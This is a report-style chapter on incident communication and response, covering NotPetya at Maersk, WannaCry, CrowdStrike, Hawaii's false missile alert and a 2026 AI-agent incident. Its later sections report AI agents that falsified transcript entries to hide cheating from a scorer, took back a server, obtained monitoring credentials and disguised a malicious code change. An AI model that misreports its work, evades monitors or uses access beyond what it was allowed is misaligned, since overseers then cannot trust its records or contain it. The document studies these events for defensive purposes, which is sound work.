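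The attack began with M.E.Doc, a program that businesses in Ukraine use for their tax accounts. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* found that attackers had used stolen credentials to manipulate the program's update server. Customers who installed the 22 June update also installed malware, which lay dormant for five days and then began to spread through their networks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the damage at about $10 billion across at least 65 countries, with three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine.

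Maersk ran M.E.Doc on one server in its Ukrainian office. The day before the NotPetya attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to that server, and the malware stole the login. It then infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers in seven minutes. After that it "basically ran out of things to infect", Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, recalled in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. Maersk had installed the security update that blocked one of NotPetya's routes, but the malware could also spread in other ways. Banks guesses that it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if no administrator had held such broad rights permanently.

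Infected machines restarted and displayed a fake message about repairing disk errors, which gave the malware time to encrypt them. The attackers' purpose was destruction, although the ransom note that followed suggested criminals who wanted money. Maersk did not fully understand the malware until three days later, when its staff and outside experts had taken the code apart.

Governments took much longer to name the attacker. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and the White House did the same within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The UK Foreign Office's statement, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, said the attack "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise".

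Banks wanted to know on the first day whether anyone was targeting Maersk in particular, because an intended target has to expect further attacks. He sent a few analysts to a nearby café to find out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, he explained that a company that knows it is collateral damage can concentrate its people on recovery. Maersk had finished rebuilding by the time governments publicly attributed the attack.

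### Maersk without its network

Staff at Maersk's operations centre in Britain raised the first warning when they noticed that some offices were not starting work and others were logging off. After checking for public holidays and bad weather, Banks ordered staff to shut down the network. The shutdown took six to eight hours, by his account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, while Wired reported that it took more than two. Even two hours is 17 times as long as the malware needed to spread. Staff had to switch machines off by hand, one by one. A support team later checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office and found that eight worked.

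Maersk's office phones ran over the same network as its other systems, so the shutdown disabled them too. In The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017), the chief executive, Soren Skou, described losing email and "all your address system" and falling back on WhatsApp on private phones. Banks had his assistant write telephone numbers on a sheet of paper. According to the security chief, Andy Powell, staff set up WhatsApp groups within minutes. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reports that Maersk has since built such tools into its contingency plans.

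Recovery depended on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may log on to which machine. Maersk kept many copies of it on servers that updated one another, and NotPetya destroyed every copy that was online. One copy survived because a power cut had disconnected its server before the attack. Wired's 2018 account places this server in Ghana and has an employee carrying its drive to Nigeria to hand it over. Banks and Powell place the server in Lagos. Either way, the drive reached the recovery team by air, and Banks thinks it saved as much as four weeks.

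Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later told the World Economic Forum that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* and many others repeated the ten-day figure. According to Supply Chain Dive, he said the work would normally take six months and that shipping volume had fallen only 20 per cent in the meantime. The stages Banks described in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* and elsewhere, together with Idaho National Laboratory's timings, point to a slower recovery.

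| Time since the attack began | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | The malware had spread through the network |
| About 80 minutes | Maersk had lost its IT systems worldwide |
| 3 days | Staff had retrieved the surviving directory and understood the malware |
| 9 days | Staff had rebuilt the directory and 2,000 laptops |
| 13 days | Global applications were running again |
| 4 weeks | Staff had rebuilt all the laptops |
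| 3 months | The business was fully back online |

Ten days is therefore about right for the core systems but not for the 45,000 PCs. The cost is also uncertain. Skou expected it to be $200 million to $300 million. Banks put it at $350 million in 2019 and, without counting lost revenue, at $700 million in 2025.

Other organisations supplied much of the capacity for the rebuild. Deloitte and IBM provided 10,000 people to help Maersk's 2,000 technology staff, and companies that had escaped the attack lent it cloud engineers. When shops ran out of the USB sticks Maersk was using to distribute the new software, it sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to their local offices. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks credits this help to the company's decision to be open about what had happened.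 He is judging his own decision, but the customs waiver is good evidence for his view, because officials could hardly have agreed to it without knowing why Maersk needed it.

Maersk now disconnects suspicious machines automatically and plans separately for operating without any IT. In 2018, malware related to NotPetya infected an employee's computer in Russia and spread no further. Banks acknowledges that this attack was not identical to NotPetya, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

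### WannaCry at the National Health Service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had faced a similar problem the month before. WannaCry, a ransomware attack that affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, hit the NHS on the morning of 12 May 2017. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the department had never tested it locally. As a result, local organisations did not know whom to tell. Some reported the attack to NHS England, which oversees health services, some to NHS Digital, which ran national IT systems, and some to the police. They also received advice from several bodies.

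NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm but didn't start the emergency arrangements that made it the single point of coordination until 6:45 pm. Its IT team had no on-call rota, so staff came in voluntarily. A security researcher outside the health service stopped the attack that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the malware.

The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. Of these, 34 were infected and locked out of their devices. The other 46 were not locked out but reported disruption, and some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. Disconnecting was a reasonable way to avoid infection, but it also cut them off from advice sent by email. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five hospitals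 had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

Officials at NHS Improvement, another national body, telephoned trusts' chief executives, and front-line staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. National bodies and trusts told the auditors that these methods worked well. Their view is probably too favourable, because people outside a messaging group may not know what they have missed. When channels are improvised, nobody is responsible for checking that every hospital has received an instruction.

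The health service concluded that it needed both a response plan with clear roles and a way to make sure essential messages get through when systems are down. It already had something close to such a plan, so the more useful lesson is to rehearse the plan with the people who will have to use it.

### The CrowdStrike failure

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC it released an update containing bad data, which a bug in its checking program had let through. Windows computers that received the update crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong* reports that the update had reached about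 8.5 million machines by then.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Others could not stay running long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers steps for repairing them, which staff often had to do one machine at a time. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

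CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent this kind of update to all of them at once. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which added to its confidence. It has since promised to release such updates to a small group first and to give customers more control over timing. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and noticed the problem, about 85,000 would have failed. With a gradual release, however, the remaining customers wait longer for protection against a new threat.

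AI developers face the same choice when they change a model or the instructions given to all its agents. They can stop a bad change in minutes, but reversing what the agents did in the meantime may take days.

### Why backups fail together

Maersk's directory had many copies, and its staff could normally reach one another by email, desk phone or internal message. All of these relied on the same network, so they were not independent safeguards. This was a common-mode failure, like the faulty COVID-19 test kit that held up many US laboratories at once. The index to Maersk's backups was also on an infected server, and the gates at the Copenhagen office stopped working when the network went down.

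Suppose a company has n safeguards, each of which fails on its own with probability p, and that some shared cause disables all of them with probability c. The probability that every safeguard fails is

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If three safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time and have no shared cause of failure, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. A shared cause with a probability of one in a thousand raises that chance to about one in a thousand. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would then barely reduce the risk, but moving one of the existing three onto separate equipment would reduce it a lot. The power cut separated one of Maersk's backups by accident. Companies can do this deliberately by keeping one backup disconnected and checking regularly that they can restore from it.

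### What an out-of-band channel needs

An out-of-band channel is a way to communicate that does not depend on the systems affected by the incident. Responders should check that the device, network, login and service provider are all independent of those systems. A second messaging service adds little if staff open it on company laptops with their company password. WhatsApp worked for Maersk because it ran on private phones over public mobile networks. It would be a poor choice for an incident at the company that runs WhatsApp, or for one in which an intruder has gained access to the phones.

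The contact list has to survive as well, which usually means keeping it on paper or on a separate device. It also has to be current. Suppose a response needs ten people and each number has a 5 per cent chance of being out of date. The chance of reaching all ten is about 60 per cent. Listing a deputy for each, with an equally reliable number, raises the chance of reaching someone in every role to about 98 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent, which they will not be if both numbers come from the same old staff directory.

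People also need to know who they are communicating with. An improvised group may include a former employee or an impostor, and forged messages are especially dangerous when an AI agent is involved. A simple precaution is to exchange phone numbers in advance and call the sender back on the listed number before acting on an order to shut something down.

The last requirement is regular use. A monthly call in which each duty officer answers and carries out a small task will reveal dead numbers, expired accounts and people who have changed jobs. At least one of these calls should take place at night or on a weekend, since the attacks of July 2026 were not confined to office hours. Staff who use the channel routinely will also turn to it without having to look up how it works.

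### When the failed system is an AI model

Responders to an AI incident increasingly use AI models to sort alerts, read logs and write fixes, so they may lose their tools along with the system under attack. Anthropic, for example, used its model Claude to search for intrusions by Claude models. A developer that had to withdraw its main model in an emergency would need another way to do this work, and a customer might lose both its product and its means of investigating what went wrong.

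Hugging Face, by contrast, lost access to its chosen tools because the model providers' safeguards blocked its requests. In July 2026 it tried to analyse the attack on its servers with leading models hosted by other companies, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face explained that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, about tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag a defender's account during an incident.

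The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. The team finished the analysis in hours and thought it would normally have taken days. The team was lucky that the model was available, since Z.ai had released it only about a month earlier.

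The episode led to a broader argument about safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. But a criminal can claim to be a defender and make the same request for help with attack code, and a model that accepts every such claim has no safeguard. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The attack is also weak evidence that safeguards do little to stop attackers, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test.

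Developers' main remedy is vetted access, in which a provider checks who a defender is and then relaxes the restrictions. OpenAI had begun one such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, before the attack. Hugging Face also sent feedback to the providers that had refused. Vetted access is useful for routine security work, but in an emergency it works only if the company has already enrolled, the approval covers the people on duty, and the provider's service is still running.

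Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, argues on the website of the training organisation SANS that a fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process. This is sound advice for a company with the hardware to run a model itself. A downloaded model keeps working if its maker closes the service or a government restricts it, as the US government did with two Anthropic models that June. Smaller organisations may not be able to run a capable model themselves and would need to arrange access to a second provider in advance. They should check that the two providers don't rent computers from the same cloud company.

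Responders should test whichever model they choose on old attack logs to see whether it refuses the work and whether staff can start it without the usual login system. They should also compare the model's conclusions with a human analysis, since a model that answers every question may still get some wrong.

### Channels between companies and governments

On the day of NotPetya, Banks telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who told him he was not the first to call. Microsoft could see that many companies had the same problem well before most of them knew about one another. Press coverage, technology firms and consulting firms later helped executives at the worst-hit companies contact one another to compare their responses. These connections were valuable, but they were open mainly to large companies whose executives could reach each other by phone.

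AI companies, their customers and governments have several more formal channels.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it carries | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Victims and developers that are not members |
| Information sharing and analysis centres | Member companies in one industry | Technical signs of attacks, such as hostile addresses | Companies that have not joined |
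| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any organisation | Reports of cyberattacks, and warnings to others | Control incidents without an intrusion |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Early events that do not meet the legal definition |
| The EU's AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Quick warnings to victims |
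| A company's security address | Anyone | Flaws and suspected break-ins | People who don't know which company to contact |

The Frontier Model Forum's channel comes closest to a direct line between developers. By March 2025, its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to exchange information in the three categories in the table. The channel can help one developer learn of a weakness that another has found. It would not have connected OpenAI with Hugging Face, which was outside the group and did not learn until 20 July whose agents had attacked it.

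Banks, electricity companies, hospitals and others have industry centres for sharing information, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new one devoted to AI. These centres are good at circulating facts that a computer can check, such as the address an attack came from. Members usually label each message to show how widely others may share it. Responding to an AI incident also requires less standard information: which model is involved, what its agents were trying to do, which credentials they hold and how to stop them. The developer may be the only one who knows this, and a victim can't request it without knowing which developer to ask.

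The legal channels are mostly for companies to report to governments, and a state office that receives a report needs a list of people to warn. Even a developer that wants to warn its victims may be unable to reach them. Anthropic, for example, could reach only two of the organisations its models had entered. A government agency could help by keeping round-the-clock contacts for developers, cloud providers and essential services, and by passing on urgent messages without first deciding who is at fault.

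These arrangements also largely leave out independent researchers, many foreign governments, and the Chinese developers whose models defenders may be using. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry, and several found OpenAI's agents on public websites in 2026. The closed groups therefore also need a published address that accepts reports from anyone, and someone has to read those reports at weekends too.

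### Why companies hold back

Liability is one reason companies stay silent during an incident. Whatever a company writes in the first hours may later become evidence in a lawsuit, and early accounts are often wrong. Lawyers therefore tend to limit who may write about the incident and who may read what is written. OpenAI published a detailed timeline in August 2026, and California sued over the same events in November. The state might well have sued anyway, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the sequence. Lee lists liability and disclosure deadlines among the questions the post-mortem leaves open.

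Maersk's experience supports being open about an incident. According to Powell, the company's candour hurt its share price briefly, and customers appreciated it. But Maersk was a victim. A developer whose own agents caused the damage has more to lose by speaking, while others get most of the benefit of an early warning.

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk by protecting companies from certain lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing signs of an attack or defensive measures. The act fits stolen credentials and software flaws fairly well, but it fits less well when an agent deceives its monitor inside a sealed test, because that may not threaten the security of anyone else's computers. The protection has also been unreliable, since Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

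California exempts incident reports filed under SB 53 from public-records requests, which removes some of companies' fear of publicity but does not give them immunity. A law could go further and bar courts from treating a company's timely warning as proof of fault, while still letting them use the underlying logs. Companies would then gain nothing by delaying the warning, and victims could still sue over the harm.

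Companies also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. A joint decision to delay products or withdraw a service can look like such an agreement. Exchanging technical warnings is much safer. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption.

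A message such as "these credentials are stolen" should therefore cause little legal difficulty, but "let us all suspend our agents until Monday" might cause legal problems. Developers could need to send the second message if, for example, several companies' agents were using the same compromised tool. They can reduce the legal risk by sharing the facts and letting each company decide for itself whether to stop. If they need to stop together, a request from a government agency would make the purpose clearer, although it would not automatically exempt them. They can also agree on the wording of such messages with their lawyers in advance, so that the duty officer doesn't have to wait for legal advice during an emergency.

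## False information and misleading evidence during a response

A message can reach the right person over a working channel and still be false. False information harms a response in three ways. A false report can make people respond to an event that never happened. Interference can keep responders from seeing or controlling a real event. Misleading evidence about the cause can lead them to blame the wrong party or choose the wrong remedy.

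### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1 per cent, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The AP (2013) reported that oil prices and US bond yields also dipped. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500.

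Prices recovered within minutes. AP posted a correction from another of its accounts at 1:12 pm, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine. Twitter suspended the hacked account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the message about 4,000 times, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Memmott (2013) reported that a group that supported Syria's government claimed responsibility.

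Traders in the flash crash of 2010 could not easily have recognised the spoof orders, but the hoax AP tweet was simple to check. The report never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out, and subscribers could have checked the wire in seconds. However, a trader who stopped to check might have had to sell at a lower price than one who didn't, so each had a reason to sell before checking. Responders to an AI incident will face similar pressure whenever waiting looks more dangerous than acting on a false alarm.

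### Hawaii's false missile alert

On Saturday 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, the authority responsible for issuing real missile alerts, issued a false one. At 8:05 am a supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the staff of the next shift. The recording included the word "exercise" three times and the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real. At 8:07 the officer chose the live alert from a menu, clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, and told people across the state to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

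The officer's colleagues knew it was a drill. The agency confirmed with the US military's Pacific Command within three minutes that there was no missile, but did not send a correction to phones and broadcasters until 8:45. The times below come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telephone networks, as reproduced in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018).

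| Time | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:10 | Confirming that there was no missile | 3 |
| 8:10 to 8:27 | Cancelling the alert, contacting others and choosing a type of message for the correction | 17 |
| 8:27 to 8:30 | Checking that choice with FEMA, the federal emergency agency | 3 |
| 8:30 to 8:45 | Logging in, writing the correction and sending it | 15 |

So 35 of the 38 minutes passed after the agency knew the alert was false. It cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the message from reaching more people but did not notify those who already had it. A state review found that the agency had started its missile drills without a plan for cancelling an alert or giving the all-clear, according to Civil Beat (2018). Staff therefore had to choose a type of message and write it during the emergency. They contacted FEMA twice for help, although they did not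 need its approval, according to a federal inspector general's review reported by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

The less formal channels were also slow. The agency's phone lines became congested, and it posted its first public correction on social media 13 minutes after the alert. The governor repeated the correction four minutes later and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018). Pacific Command's operations centre could not receive text messages, so it never directly saw the alert it was being asked about.

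During Hawaii's false missile alert, residents who looked for confirmation could easily have been misled, because television, radio and phones all carried the same agency's alert. The record of a 2018 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), includes one member of Congress's recollection of a television banner with the words "PACOM confirms", referring to the military's Pacific Command.

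An FCC official testified that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one person had misunderstood the drill. The software's confirmation question was a much weaker safeguard because it went to that same person. The agency that sent the alert has since added a function for sending a false-alarm message. An AI developer that can order every customer to suspend an agent should also have a correction ready to send over the same channel. The correction should only withdraw the warning, because restarting the agents is a separate decision.

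### The attack on Ukraine's power companies

Unlike Hawaii's officials, some operators in a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid could not use their own systems. On 23 December, attackers took remote control of computers at three electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across a screen though nobody there was touching the mouse. When they tried to log back in, they found that the attackers had changed the password.

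The attackers also worked to slow the recovery. They disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers and flooded call centres with calls so that customers could not report outages. Engineers still restored supply within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but repairing the control systems took months.

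Manual control worked because the equipment allowed it and the companies had people who knew how to use it. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to manual control is an engineer at the data centre who can disconnect the right machines without using the compromised network. This would matter most if agents could interfere with what responders saw, as OpenAI's agents might have done with the monitoring credentials they obtained in July 2026. But six hours is too long if an agent can do irreversible damage within one hour.

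### Planted clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi, the official website and other systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, as the opening ceremony began. Analysts soon found features that resembled the work of hackers linked to North Korea, China and Russia. The malware's makers had planted evidence against someone else, going further than the makers of NotPetya, who had disguised their attack as ransomware the year before.

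The best evidence against North Korea was a hidden record in one of the files, left by the software used to build the program and listing the tools involved. It exactly matched the record in older malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the file. The record listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program relied on features that did not exist until years later, which showed that someone had copied the record from the older malware.

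This proved that the clue was false, but not who had planted it. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, traced the attackers' documents and servers instead, and linked them to earlier Russian operations. Attackers can plant this kind of evidence too, but they would have to start long before the attack. In October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

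How far a clue should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely it would be if the suspect were innocent:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | suspect did it) / P(clue | someone else did it)

As an invented example, suppose the odds that North Korea was involved start at 1 to 1, and the matching record would appear in 90 per cent of North Korean attacks. If other attackers would produce the record only by coincidence, say once in 1,000 attacks, finding it raises the odds to 900 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that another attacker would copy it on purpose, finding it raises the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Even an exact match is therefore a poor reason to retaliate if the clue is easy to copy.

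The organisers didn't wait for an answer. They rebuilt their systems overnight, and most were working again by the next morning.

### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

A government facing a larger attack might not be able to postpone deciding who was to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested this for RAND, a US research organisation, with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In each of four two-hour discussions, a different group of 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

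In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

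During the first turn, the players could not tell whether China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else was responsible for the attack, and each answer called for a different response. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which would require moves to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The players also did not know whether more attacks were coming, which inclined them towards more aggressive measures.

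They therefore recommended building the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Isolating a data centre is not strictly "no-regret", because it cuts off the centre's other users, but a mistaken isolation is much easier to reverse than a military confrontation.

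Once the players knew about the agents, they wanted ways to counterattack and a private channel to China, set up in advance. In one run they realised that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications too. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

The exercise is good evidence that informed people would find uncertainty about the attacker very disruptive. It is weaker evidence that attribution is the most important capability, because the designers built the first turn around an unattributed attack. They also revealed the attacker after a week, far sooner than governments blamed Russia for NotPetya. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and none faced the consequences of a wrong decision. The exercise also could not show whether a recommendation would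 have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would at least show whether their decisions change.

### Falsified records in the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the evidence that investigators later examined. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research. More than 7 per cent contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

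*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, describes the falsified entries that the investigators found as small tests that were easy to notice. But 7 per cent is a minimum, since a perfect forgery would not have been counted. The investigators argue that if agents had managed larger forgeries, some half-successful attempts should also have turned up, and none did. This is reasonable, but the transcripts they studied ended on 13 July, and agents regained control of the message board's server on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they could not rule it out.

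The records also had unintentional gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none showed when individual actions happened. The investigators had to estimate those times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart and describing nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make the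 deception clear. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

An agent's transcript is therefore like a suspect's statement. It can be very informative, but investigators need to check it against evidence the agent could not change. Using a model from another developer to read the transcript would reduce the risk that the reader shares the agent's habits, though the two models may still make similar mistakes. People should also check a random sample of the reading model's claims against the original records. If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. At ten minutes a claim, this takes ten hours of work, which is too slow for deciding whether to stop an agent but reasonable before restarting one.

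Evidence is harder to fake when separate organisations collect it. On 20 July, credentials and a server name connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. Both had also found the same account at a third company. To fake that match, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records consistently.

### What it costs to check

Suppose that at 2 am someone claiming to represent an AI developer messages the duty officer at a cloud provider. The sender writes that the developer's agents are attacking hospitals from one customer's machines and asks the provider to delete the customer's account at once. The message could be genuine, a mistake or a forgery by someone who wants to ruin the customer. If the attack is real, the harm doubles every hour. The times below are invented, and each row shows how much the harm grows if the officer takes only that step before the attack stops.

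| Step | Time | Growth in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the customer's outgoing connections | 2 minutes | 2 per cent |
| Call the developer back on a known number | 5 minutes | 6 per cent |
| Find a second, independent source | 20 minutes | 26 per cent |
| Compare the report with protected logs | 60 minutes | 100 per cent |

Calling the developer back would expose a forged message, but not an honest mistake by its staff. The line used for these calls must also stay free when many others are calling. After the false alert in Hawaii, Pacific Command set up dedicated conference lines so that its leaders could reach the operations centre regardless of call volume.

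A second source is useful only if it didn't get its information from the first. The officer could ask one of the hospitals whether it is under attack, or check the provider's own traffic records. Asking another company that received the same warning would add nothing. Decoys can provide independent evidence much faster. For example, as soon as somebody tries a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, responders have strong evidence of an intrusion. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, recommends using decoys liberally against AI agents, which cannot easily tell them from real credentials. OpenAI is adding decoy-based alarms to its research systems.

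Protected logs take longest to consult, and the provider must set them up in advance. One method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), entry(n))

H is a standard function whose result changes unpredictably when its input changes, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the system sends its latest fingerprint to a separate computer every minute, rewriting older entries later will leave a mismatch. This protects entries once they are written, but it doesn't help if an entry was false from the start, as some in the July transcripts were. The log should therefore come from equipment outside the agent's control, such as the provider's network.

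If the officer completes all three checks in turn before acting, the harm grows to about 2.7 times its original size in 85 minutes. If colleagues run the checks at the same time, the harm still doubles. Blocking the connections first limits the growth to about 2 per cent, assuming the attack depends on those connections. The officer and colleagues can then run the checks. If the message is a forgery, the call-back reveals this and the customer is offline for only about five minutes. An honest mistake might take the full hour to discover. Either way, the officer should not delete the account that night, because deletion would destroy evidence and could not be undone.

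Hugging Face's responders could not tell real malicious software from harmless test code that the agents had left behind, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS. This remedy did not require a full explanation of the attack, and Lee argues that it is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that may be partly invented. Rebuilding takes time and disrupts service, and responders should save the old records first so that investigators can later find out how the intruder got in.

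Acting before checking also lets anyone who learns the provider's rule take a customer offline for five minutes with each fake message. After one forgery, the provider can reduce this risk by calling back before it blocks that customer again, but if the next warning is genuine, the five-minute delay lets the harm grow by a further 6 per cent.

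## Plans, exercises and investigations

The cloud provider's duty officer can block a customer in two minutes only if someone has decided in advance that blocking comes first and the officer has practised it. In October 2026, three US agencies published advice on this kind of preparation. Johnson calls the advice the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

### The US practices of October 2026

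NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column of the table, which is not part of the guidance, suggests how an auditor could test each stage.

| Stage | Practices | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Can an agent reach an address outside its approved list? |
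| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | How long does a planted breach take to reach a person? |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Containing and shutting down unwanted activity | Can staff stop every copy of an agent and still read its records? |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Does the agents' earlier route fail when testers try it? |
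| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Can the developer reach a victim at night? |

Some of the advice is specific enough to test in an afternoon. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, so a tester can try an address not on the list. They also recommend single-use infrastructure and restricted communication between agents, so a tester can leave a note during one run and look for it from another. OpenAI's software server would have failed that test in May 2026. The advice also includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which anyone can test by sending a report and timing the reply.

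Other items are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has complied. The agencies want developers to be able to stop agents "rapidly" but set no time limit, and they recommend drills without saying how often. A company that rehearses every month and one that rehearses every five years can both claim to follow the advice. Whether a company abides by "good engineering practices" is also a matter of opinion.

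The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration errors. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had assumed the opposite when they trusted that their tests had no internet connection. The agencies' advice is hard to test, but it would change how developers design everything else.

According to Johnson, the guidance also cautions against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. Developers can partly follow the advice by using network limits or caps on new credentials, which work without anyone interpreting what an agent wrote.

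Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, once told about the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is sensible for a restart, but it could delay a pause by hours if on-call staff take it as a reason to wait for an executive. A developer should therefore state in its shutdown policy that staff need not wait for an executive before pausing a project.

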